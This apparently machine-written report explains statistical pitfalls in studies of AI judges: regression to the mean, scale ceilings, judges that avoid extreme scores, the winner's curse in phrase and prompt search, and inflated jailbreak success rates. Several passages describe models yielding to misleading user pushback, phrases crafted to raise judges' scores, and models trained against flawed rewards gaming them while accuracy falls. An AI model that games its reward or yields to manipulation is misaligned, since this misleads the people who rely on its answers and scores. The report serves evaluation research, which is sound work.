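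However, an unchanged spread does not rule out real compression. Chiolero and colleagues warn that the spread can grow simply because individuals change by different amounts. If the cue that compresses the constructed scores also raised a random half of them by a point and lowered the rest by a point, the standard deviation would be 1.67, almost the same as before the cue.

### How noise hides a real effect

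In the constructed set, the 500 highest-scoring answers average 7.36 on the first scoring and 7.31 after the working cue. Regression to the mean lowers their average by 0.54 and the cue raises it by 0.5, so a researcher who tested only high-scoring answers would conclude that the cue does nothing. Researchers can easily make this selection by accident, for example by dropping low-scoring answers before the experiment starts.

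Real effects can also cancel each other. A cue that raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point leaves the average at 6. The individual changes vary more, though, with a standard deviation of 1.8 compared with 1.5 for a rerun without the cue. Gupta and colleagues found opposite effects in two small models that faced the same misleading arguments on the same 36 questions. They took the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the user's pushback and put it, slightly reworded, in the original question. Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 percentage points more often, and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The two changes average to a rise of 5.6 points (calculated here), which is not close to the result for either model.

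Counting changed verdicts can hide an effect too. Suppose an argument raises the chance that the judge chooses the named answer from 50% to 75% on each of the 400 near-ties, and a coin toss decides which answer to name. The argument opposes the first verdict in 200 of them, and 150 of those verdicts change. It supports the first verdict in the other 200, and only 50 change. The total is 200 changes, the same number as in a rerun without the argument. The effect is visible only in the direction of the changes, with 150 toward the named answer and 50 away from it.

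Running a model at temperature 0 can hide an effect. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a model that yields in 20% of random samples will still not yield in its single most likely reply. Scoring only that reply would give a rate of zero. They therefore sampled 20 replies per question in each condition.

Misread verdicts weaken a real difference. Suppose a program or a second model extracts the judge's verdict from its written reply, and records the opposite verdict at random in a share e of cases. If the true share of A verdicts is q, the recorded share is:

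q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

If a program misreads a fraction e of a judge's verdicts, equally often in each direction, a true rate p is measured as e + (1 − 2e)p. The first e cancels when two conditions of an experiment are compared, so the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% misreading, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. With 25% it appears as 5, and with 50% it disappears. The factor is different if misreading is more common in one direction. In a before-and-after count, the same errors create apparent changes. If the program misread 10% of verdicts, independently each time, a judge whose verdicts never changed would appear to change 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them.

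Small samples are the most familiar reason for missing an effect. If a researcher picks 20 answers at random from the constructed set and adds the working cue, a standard paired test will detect the half-point effect about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 75 answers.

### Showing that a cue has no effect

A non-significant result does not show that a manipulation had no effect, though researchers often report it that way. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that the effect may be negligible, or the data may be too few or too noisy to reveal it. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases.

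The researcher first decides how large an effect would have to be to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this the smallest effect size of interest. If it is 0.2 points in either direction, the usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is 0.2 or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −0.2 or less. A researcher who can reject both concludes that any effect is too small to matter. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

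With the inert cue on all 1,000 answers, the interval would typically run from −0.08 to 0.08, which is good evidence that any effect of the cue is too small to matter. With 20 answers, it would run from about −0.59 to 0.59 even if the average change were exactly zero, so the data would be compatible with both no effect and the working cue's full half-point effect. A large study can also detect a real but negligible effect. If a cue raised all 1,000 scores by 0.1, the result would typically be significant and still pass the equivalence test.

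Gupta and colleagues applied this reasoning to the placement of the reply instruction. In a test with written answers, moving the instruction changed the rate at which Qwen3-4B adopted the user's answer by only 0.7 points over 196 questions. That change passed an equivalence test with limits of ±4.5 points, so they reported that placement had no effect there. They called the 7.8-point drop on 36 multiple-choice questions unresolved, although it was not significant either (p = 0.10). Their caution was justified, since a rerun with a higher-precision copy of the model gave a drop of 11.1 points (p = 0.046). Their decision to widen the equivalence limits to ±15.2 points for the smaller test because it had fewer questions is harder to defend, since a 15-point shift is just as important when the sample is small.

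An equivalence test accounts for imprecision but doesn't correct the bias from selecting items by their scores. For the 500 highest-scoring answers, the 90% interval for the change after the working cue would typically run from −0.15 to 0.06. That is within the ±0.2 equivalence margin, so the test would indicate that the cue has no effect, even though it raised every score by half a point.

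## How do scale limits and uneven leniency create false effects?

Averaging many runs removes noise, and with it regression to the mean, but it doesn't remove the limits of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, an excellent answer and a perfect one both get a 5 (a ceiling effect), and a bad answer and a terrible one both get a 1 (a floor effect). Some judges also score mostly near the middle of the scale, which psychologists call central tendency. All three can make a cue that affects all answers equally seem to affect some more than others.

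### The same push at 2 and at 4.8

Suppose a judge's impression of an answer can exceed 5, but the highest score it can record is 5. Flattery raises every impression by half a point. A researcher adds flattery to human-written answers, which start at 2, and to AI-written answers, which start at 4.8.

| Answers | Impression without flattery | Impression with flattery | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
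| Human-written | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| AI-written | 4.8 | 5.3 | +0.2 |

The difference-in-differences, which is the change in one group minus the change in the other, is 0.3 points here. Statisticians call a nonzero value an interaction, meaning that the effect depends on the group. The researcher would conclude that the judge is easier to flatter about human writing, although flattery moved every impression by the same amount. Assigning the flattery at random doesn't prevent this error, and testing more answers only narrows the confidence interval around 0.3. Whole-number scores have the same problem. If 80 answers score 5 out of 5 and 20 score 4, their average is 4.8, and no cue can raise it by more than 0.2.

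The interaction reverses if the researcher measures the effect as a share of the distance to the top of the scale. Flattery closes a sixth of that distance for the human-written answers (0.5 of 3 points) and all of it for the AI-written ones (0.2 of 0.2), so by this measure flattery affects the judge more when the answers are AI-written.

Statisticians have other objections to this kind of comparison. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordered categories is not well defined, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, also call the method problematic for outcomes with a restricted range and recommend models designed for them.

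A simple check is to repeat the comparison on several scales. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on an easy test and from 57% to 66% on real data. The gain was larger on the easy test in percentage points, in log-odds and in the share of remaining errors removed, so the direction of the interaction doesn't depend on which of these scales is used, but its size does. In percentage points, 78.5% of the improvement failed to carry over to real data, compared with 60.0% when measured as error reduction.

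A scale's ceiling doesn't always distort the estimated effect much. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalized AI-written scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. On one question about spending, the scenarios raised the share of people choosing the highest answer from 3.8% to 10.7%. The estimated effect was 0.49 standard deviations with ordinary regression and 0.53 with a Tobit model, which treats the highest answer as meaning "at least this much".

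### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to score clock drawings, a common screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human scorers had rated 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had rated 5.

Any imperfect scorer would show some of this pull toward the middle, because a mistake about a 0 can only be too high and a mistake about a 5 can only be too low. The human scores are also noisy, so regression to the mean adds to the pull. An image model trained on the same kind of human scores is a fairer comparison because it faces both problems. It erred toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 seems to have some central tendency of its own. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised the share of 5s it recognized from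 22% to 52%, but raised the share of 0s only from 35% to 41%.

A judge that tends to avoid giving a 5 effectively has a ceiling at 4. A cue that improves the judge's assessment of an answer already scoring 4 may then appear to have no effect.

Scores can also be compressed more in one condition of an experiment than in another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers already known to be correct or incorrect on a five-point scale. When they did not see the right answer, they gave the correct ones an average of 3.91 and the incorrect ones 2.32. When they saw it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 points to 3.30. A cue that raised an answer's score by a tenth of the gap would add 0.16 points when judges don't see the right answer and 0.33 when they do (calculated here). A researcher could mistake this difference for evidence that showing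 judges the right answer makes them twice as easy to manipulate.

### Judges that agree on the ranking but not on the effect

Researchers often validate a judge by checking that it ranks items in the same order as another judge or a person. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) found that this check can miss large differences in how judges use a scale. The study tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played the user in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. In most conversations, but not in the controls, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, a companion or a substitute for other people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then scored every reply on a scale where 0 means the chatbot maintained a boundary, 1 is neutral, and 3 means it actively encouraged the attachment.

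The two judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.98). However, when conversations with one kind of escalation were compared with control conversations, the Claude judge's scores rose significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons and the GPT judge's in only 12. The two disagreed about significance in ten comparisons, and in seven of those the judges' effects went in opposite directions.

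The Claude judge gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies, while the GPT judge gave a 0 to 8.9%. Control conversations therefore averaged 0.29 with the Claude judge and 1.21 with the GPT judge. Singh and colleagues attribute the judges' disagreement to this difference, because a higher starting score leaves less room for escalation to raise it.

Less room on the scale can explain why effects shrank, but not why some reversed. The scale's wording may explain the reversals. In an ordinary conversation about homework, the chatbot has no boundary to maintain, so 1 is a reasonable score. If the user declares a deep attachment and the chatbot gently declines, the reply deserves a 0. A judge that followed the scale literally would record a fall, while one that gave both replies 0 would record no change. A literal reading would fit the GPT judge's results for the two Claude chatbots, which had the lowest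 scores overall and showed negative effects for all three kinds of escalation.

Ratios are just as unreliable. The highest-scoring chatbot's average was 7.1 times the lowest-scoring chatbot's with the Claude judge, but only 2.4 times with the GPT judge. Adding half a point to both of the Claude judge's averages, 0.99 and 0.14, would cut its ratio to 2.3 (calculated here).

A judge and a person can disagree in the same way. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared their ratings of program code before and after an AI model tidied it. Both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times larger in the judge's ratings, almost entirely because the judge and the person scored the untidied code differently. With only one human rater, the comparison can't show which of them was wrong.

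Strictness can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers, because a strict judge may score them lower than other judges do and still rank them first. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, GPT-5.6 Terra seemed biased against its own answers by 0.75 points in a comparison of raw scores from different judges. Yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing ones.

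### Do AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers?

Uneven leniency can look like favoritism when one group has more weak items than another. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and classed texts above 15% as AI-assisted. Their main data came from ICLR 2024 and 2025, which also published the papers they rejected.

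On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and gave AI-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points looks like favoritism. Adjusting for subject area in a regression hardly changed the difference (0.376, 95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532).

Those figures compare reviews of different papers. Sharma and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. AI-assisted reviews gave scores that were 0.340 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human-written ones. The difference between these two gaps was 0.096, smaller than in the comparison across papers, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.058, one-sided).

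The researchers' explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers in general, and that more of the AI-assisted papers are weak. They measured each paper's quality by the rating in one human review, which they set aside. Where that rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews rated papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. The gap shrank to almost zero for better papers.

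In the published counts, about 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the lowest quality group, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. If AI-assisted reviews added 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, AI-assisted papers would gain 0.11 points more on average than human-written ones, even without favoritism (calculated here). That is enough to account for all of the within-paper difference of 0.096, but less than a third of the original 0.376. Most of the original difference disappeared in the within-paper comparison, so that part probably came from other differences between the papers that received each kind of review.

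A little favoritism could remain. Within the four quality groups, the paired differences ranged from −0.090 to 0.369, and none was significant. Their average, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers in each group, is 0.05 points (calculated here), but the groups contained only 29 to 173 such papers. A regression restricted to papers of middling quality still gave a significant interaction of about 0.5. However, this regression compares different papers, and a single noisy review is a poor measure of quality, so papers in the same group may have differed in quality.

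The study also had GPT-4o write entire reviews, where compression produced a much larger false effect. GPT-4o rated nearly every paper 6 or 7, regardless of quality. At ICLR 2025, it scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and human-written papers 1.62 points higher. The 0.625-point difference between these gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.0018).

A reviewer who gave every paper the same mark would show this pattern too. Its generosity to a paper would be that mark minus the human rating, so its apparent favoritism would equal the gap between the average human ratings of human-written and AI-assisted papers. Those averages were 5.12 and 4.15, so the reviewer would seem to favor AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points (calculated here from the 2024 and 2025 averages). Among accepted papers, the human averages were 6.47 and 6.48, so the same reviewer would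 show practically no favoritism. GPT-4o also showed almost none among accepted papers, with a difference of −0.038.

### When an experiment gives two groups different items

The mismatch between weak and strong papers came from real submissions, but an experiment can create a mismatch by accident. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage by having them judge applications with names chosen to signal race and gender. In the main experiment, every application appeared with every name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant bias after correction for the number of tests.

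A smaller experiment reworded the instructions for rating job applications. With the first new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names averaged 3.43, a gap of 0.32 standard deviations. The main experiment had found almost no gap with the original wording, so the slight change in phrasing seemed to have made the models biased.

The gap of 0.42 points came from the rule that matched names to applications in the smaller experiment. The rule gave each application only certain names, and Black names happened to go to weaker applications. With the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, and the ones that received White names averaged 3.39. This 0.43-point difference between the applications accounts for the whole gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the interaction between race and wording on applications that both groups shared, it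 was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06). It was 0.01 when they reran the experiment with the same mix of names on every application.

### Telling a judge about an earlier low score

A scale limit can also be the wrong explanation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether judges give an answer a lower score when they see that it scored badly before. Eight judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition they saw only the answer, in another they also learned that it was a revision, and in a third they saw an attempt number and an earlier score as well. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the mark needed for acceptance. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which produced 185,271 valid scores.

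The full set of information lowered seven judges' average scores by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. The fall was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. For Claude, the share of scores high enough for acceptance fell by 22 percentage points. Regression to the mean can't explain these results, because nobody used these judges' scores to choose the 20 answers.

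A ceiling could matter, though, because the answers were fairly good and many scores were close to 5. Usually a ceiling would hide part of a fall, since an impression that drops from 5.4 to 4.9 lowers the recorded score by only 0.1. But it could also create a false fall if the extra information made the judges more erratic. Suppose a judge's impressions average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the recorded scores average 4.78. If the standard deviation grew to 1 and the average impression stayed the same, the recorded average would fall to 4.49, because high impressions would be cut off at 5 while low ones counted in full. Both recorded averages were calculated for this report, assuming a normal distribution.

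The study checked for this by setting aside the scores near the top. In 60 combinations of judge and answer, the average score without the extra information was at least 3 but below 4.5. The information lowered the average in 50 of the 60, by a mean of 0.227 points (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343), close to the mean fall of 0.247 across all eight judges (calculated here). Picking combinations with lower initial averages shouldn't have created the effect either, because regression to the mean would tend to raise those scores.

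In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether the falls were larger near the ceiling. They were somewhat larger in the raw comparison, but the estimate became too imprecise to be conclusive after adjustment for the judge and the type of task. The researchers concluded that a ceiling is not sufficient to explain the falls, but it may still have enlarged some of them.

An experiment with categories supports them, since categories have no top or bottom. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three classes, with and without a randomly chosen wrong label presented as the earlier verdict. Showing the wrong label raised the share of messages given that label from 11.4% to 18.7%. The study also reports that 10.2% of the verdicts that were correct without the label switched to it when it was shown, but some of those might also have switched in a second run without the label.

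The study still supports the finding that many judges become harsher when told about an earlier low score. The evidence that they are drawn toward the number itself is weaker. Every earlier score was below 4, so the study can't show whether a high one would raise the judges' scores. On one story that GPT-4.1 scored, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. No condition included an irrelevant number in the same format, so the attempt number or the layout of the added text may have contributed to the drop in scores.

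## How much of an effect comes from trying many times and keeping the best?

Someone looking for a phrase that raises an AI judge's scores will usually try more than one. They might try a hundred and report the one that worked best. Chance usually contributes to the best of many noisy results, so that result tends to overstate the phrase's real effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can make a useless phrase appear to raise scores.

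Suppose a judge gives an answer 6 points on average, and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A researcher tests 100 phrases by adding each one to a separate copy of the answer and having the judge score each copy once. None of the phrases has any effect. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of the 100 scores will average about 7.25, so the best phrase will seem to add about 1.25 points. If the judge scores that copy again, the expected score is 6.

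The false gain equals the noise multiplied by κ, the expected highest value among K random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. κ is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The false gain therefore grows slowly as the researcher tries more phrases, and it shrinks faster as they collect more scores per phrase. With 100 phrases, averaging 25 scores for each would cut the noise to 0.1 points and the false gain to 0.25.

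A control has to go through the same selection process as the winning phrase. A single rerun of the original answer will average 6, which makes the phrase look effective. If the researcher instead reruns the original 100 times and keeps the highest score, that score will also average 7.25.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Some phrases do affect judges, so a winning phrase may be better than the others as well as luckier. The regression formula given earlier, applied to phrases instead of answers, estimates how much of its lead is real:

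expected true lead = r × observed lead

Both leads are measured from the average of all the phrases tried, and r is the reliability of the phrases' scores. If the standard deviation is 0.25 points for the true effects and 0.5 for the noise, r is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2. The highest-scoring of 100 phrases would then appear to be 1.40 points above the average phrase, but its expected true lead would be only 0.2 × 1.40 = 0.28 points.

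The rule assumes that the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, and that the noise is independent and equally large for every phrase. The value of r must also be measured on the phrases themselves, because reliability on one set of items may not hold for another, as Zhu showed. The rule gives the winner's lead over the average phrase, so the winner can still be worse than no phrase if most phrases lower the score.

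Reporting only apparent successes makes the overstatement worse. Suppose a phrase truly lowers scores by 0.5 points, and the noise in the comparison is also 0.5. The phrase will seem to raise scores about 16% of the time, by an average of 0.26 points (calculated here).

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the rule for the best of several candidates and test it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a task such as classifying questions. The system kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one. The noise came mainly from the choice of test items, since a version can happen to suit the few items used to test it. With 16 test items, only 1% to 51% of the best version's lead over the others remained on other items. The rule predicted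 these shares with an average error of 6 percentage points. It tended to overestimate them when a few rewrites were very bad, because the true effects were then far from normally distributed.

The errors persisted over many rounds. When the systems reused 16 items throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, also had inflated scores. With 16 items, its estimated improvement on a set of banking queries was 18.8 points, when the real improvement was about 1.2.

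The winner's curse is usually smaller on large public benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that it inflates the top score on 14 of them by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, they lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That correction is small, but the median new record on the benchmark in 2025 beat the previous one by only 0.8 points.

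### Succeeding at least once in many tries

Studies of manipulation often count an attempt as successful if it works at least once in k tries. If p is the chance that a verdict changes on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one change is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 5% chance per try, ten tries give 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. A study that compared ten manipulated tries with one untouched rerun could therefore report an effect of 35 percentage points for a manipulation that does nothing. If the manipulation raised the chance per try to 8%, the ten-try rate would be 57%. The correct excess is 17 points over ten untouched reruns, not 52 points over a single one. (The same problem affects a judge challenged for ten turns in one conversation, though the turns are not independent.)

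The formula also assumes that every item has the same chance of changing. In the reruns described earlier, a minority of items produced most of the changes, which makes repeated tries less productive than the formula predicts. The table shows three ways an average chance of 5% could arise, with all figures calculated for this report.

| Chance of change per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
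| 5% for every item | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Varies smoothly between items | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% for a tenth of items, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The middle row uses a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities that differ between items. Its shape parameters are α = 0.1 and β = 1.9. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the chance of no success in k tries as B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this chance falls roughly in proportion to k^−α when k is large. A small α means many items almost never change, so further tries add little.

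A researcher therefore can't convert a one-try control rate into a ten-try rate without knowing how the chances vary between items, but can avoid the problem by running the control ten times.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a related criticism of attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make an AI system break its rules succeed. Comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-many rate, they argue, is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. When they sampled replies to 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, the average one-try success rate was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the spread across requests changed greatly. Two settings with the same average one-try rate can therefore have very different rates over many tries.

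### When a judge's mistakes count as successful attacks

Many safety studies use a judge to decide whether an attack produced a harmful reply, and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any reply. The more replies the judge checks, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of being counted as successful (calculated here, assuming independent errors).

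*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such verdicts against human labels. The researchers attacked four openly available models with 100 harmful requests, using five methods, one of which tried up to 10,000 random variations of a request. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged the replies it rated harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. The paper reports 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but the counts imply the reverse. The paper also states that replies became rarer as the human harm ratings rose, which fits the counts, so probably only about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful.

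To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. In their main example, the method that tried thousands of variations had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

This is good evidence that repeated sampling inflated the reported rates, but the correction may go too far. The correction suits a request with one flagged reply. If a request has five flagged replies, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% (calculated here). The real chance could be lower if the judge makes the same mistake on all five. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request for this reason.

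The title comes from a second test, in which four other judges classified a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies and were right only slightly more than half the time. The set contained only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and its harmless replies were all ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The result shows that judges are poor at checking another judge's positives, not that they are close to guessing on all replies.

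The same selection affects the paper's finding that replies did not become more harmful as attacks were refined. If the early attacks mostly produced refusals, the judge would have removed those refusals from the sample, and the few remaining replies could have been as harmful as those from later attacks. The researchers acknowledge that their filter may explain this result.

### Choosing the highest-scored answer

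A reward model usually gives the same text the same score, so rerunning it reveals almost no noise. Luck affects the scores when a system samples new answers, because the reward model overrates some of them and underrates others. In the notation used earlier, the score is Q + B, where Q is the answer's true quality and B is the reward model's stable error about it. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest score, which favours both high quality and large positive errors.

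If quality Q and error B are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(B)) times the gain in reward. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 16 answers will score 2.5 points above the mean, with 1.25 points from quality and 1.25 from error. Scoring the same answer again won't expose the error, because it repeats exactly. The rerun reliability would be 1, and using it as r would wrongly attribute the whole gain to quality.

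Hu and Tang use the term "regressional Goodhart" for a passive selection effect of this kind, in which nothing has manipulated the reward model. The term combines regression to the mean with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target. The chosen answer is worse than its score suggests but still better than an average answer.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much answer quality improves when a judge's scores are used to pick the best of several answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The higher figure partly reflects agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help a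 system choose between answers to one prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

Five judges on a shared sample of about 500 prompts showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
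| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are close because, if scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, choosing the highest-scored answer recovers a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation between scores and quality within a prompt (calculated here). Ties can lower that share. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and several answers almost always shared the top one, so the final choice was often random.

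Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised its recovery from 21% to 61%. But when GPT-4.1 mini chose among four answers to each of 100 prompts, it recovered only 12% by comparing every pair and 26% by scoring each answer separately. Landesberg also tested the more usual arrangement, in which one model writes all four answers. Recovery was 2%, but that figure is very uncertain because the test used only 24 prompts.

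### When the reward model has a flaw to exploit

Selection is more dangerous when a reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A good one (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each come up 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) comes up 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the bad answer first, the good one second, and the mediocre one last.

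With one sample, average quality is 0.74. Choosing the answer with the highest reward model score out of four raises it to 0.84, because the bad answer seldom appears. Average quality falls to 0.76 with 16 samples and 0.54 with 64, since a set of 64 includes the bad answer 73% of the time (calculated here from the example's probabilities). The same flawed reward model can therefore look useful with few samples and harmful with many.

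Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Whether or Where?* when quality should fall as n grows. This depends on the reward model's largest errors, because best-of-64 picks an answer from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising. If very large errors are common enough, quality rises at first and then falls back to that of a random answer, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the errors are largest for bad answers, even normal errors can make selection worse than picking at random.

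Comparing best-of-n with a random choice can help distinguish passive selection from a deeper flaw. When errors are independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so best-of-n can't do worse on average than a random choice (derived here). If it does worse on average, the errors must be related to quality.

Gui and colleagues then examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from a data set released in 2024. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. For one reward model, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at best-of-32. For three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points, so choosing the program they scored highest was worse than choosing one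 at random. Those three had a real flaw, because luck unrelated to quality can't produce that result. The other combinations could still fail with more than 32 answers.

A change in input format can also create a failure. On competition mathematics, a reward model called Tulu worked well when it received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and had fallen by 6 points at best-of-256. Masking the question but keeping its place in the conversation caused no clear fall, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation.

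### Training and rewriting against a fixed score

Best-of-n leaves the model writing the answers unchanged, whereas training and repeated prompt revision can make answers that exploit a judge's flaw much more common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes this adaptation from selection and describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for written explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The winner's curse could account for part of such a rise if the test was small, but new explanations written in the same vocabulary would still tend to pass because the judge's flaw would remain.

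Researchers have known about the problem in training since at least 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against a reward model eventually lowered quality while the reward kept rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happened with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The experiment's measure of true quality was itself a reward model, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, so the results didn't directly show what people would have thought of the answers.

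In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers used an imperfect reward to train a model on legal questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. On 320 other questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Since the researchers tested accuracy on questions outside the training data, a lucky choice of questions can't explain a loss this large. The changes in style suggest what the reward favoured, but they don't prove which feature caused the loss.

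### Confirming the winner on fresh data

The basic remedy is to choose the winner with one set of scores and measure its effect with another. The researcher who tried 100 phrases would score the best one again, along with the original answer. If the first gain was only run-to-run noise, it would disappear.

Scoring the same text again is not always enough, because a reward model, or a judge at temperature 0, may repeat the error that made the phrase win. The phrase may also happen to suit the answers used in the search. The researcher should therefore score new answers with and without the phrase.

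If the gain persists, researchers need an independent measure of quality to interpret it, such as human ratings or, for computer code, test results, because rewriting an answer to win a higher score may also have improved it. If the score rises on fresh answers but independently measured quality does not, the evaluator has a real weakness, and this stable error is the effect that researchers studying manipulation are looking for.

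The fresh test must be large enough to be informative. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of each system's instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too much error to detect a modest improvement, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Shrinking each gain by its estimated reliability removed most of the average overstatement without new items, but the average gain for particular tasks and models was still off by up to 8.5 points.

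When items are scarce, researchers can split them repeatedly, choosing a winner on one part and scoring it on the rest. Xu and colleagues did this 200 times per benchmark to test their correction for the inflation that comes from picking the highest scorer. The correction estimates that inflation from random resamples of the tasks. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

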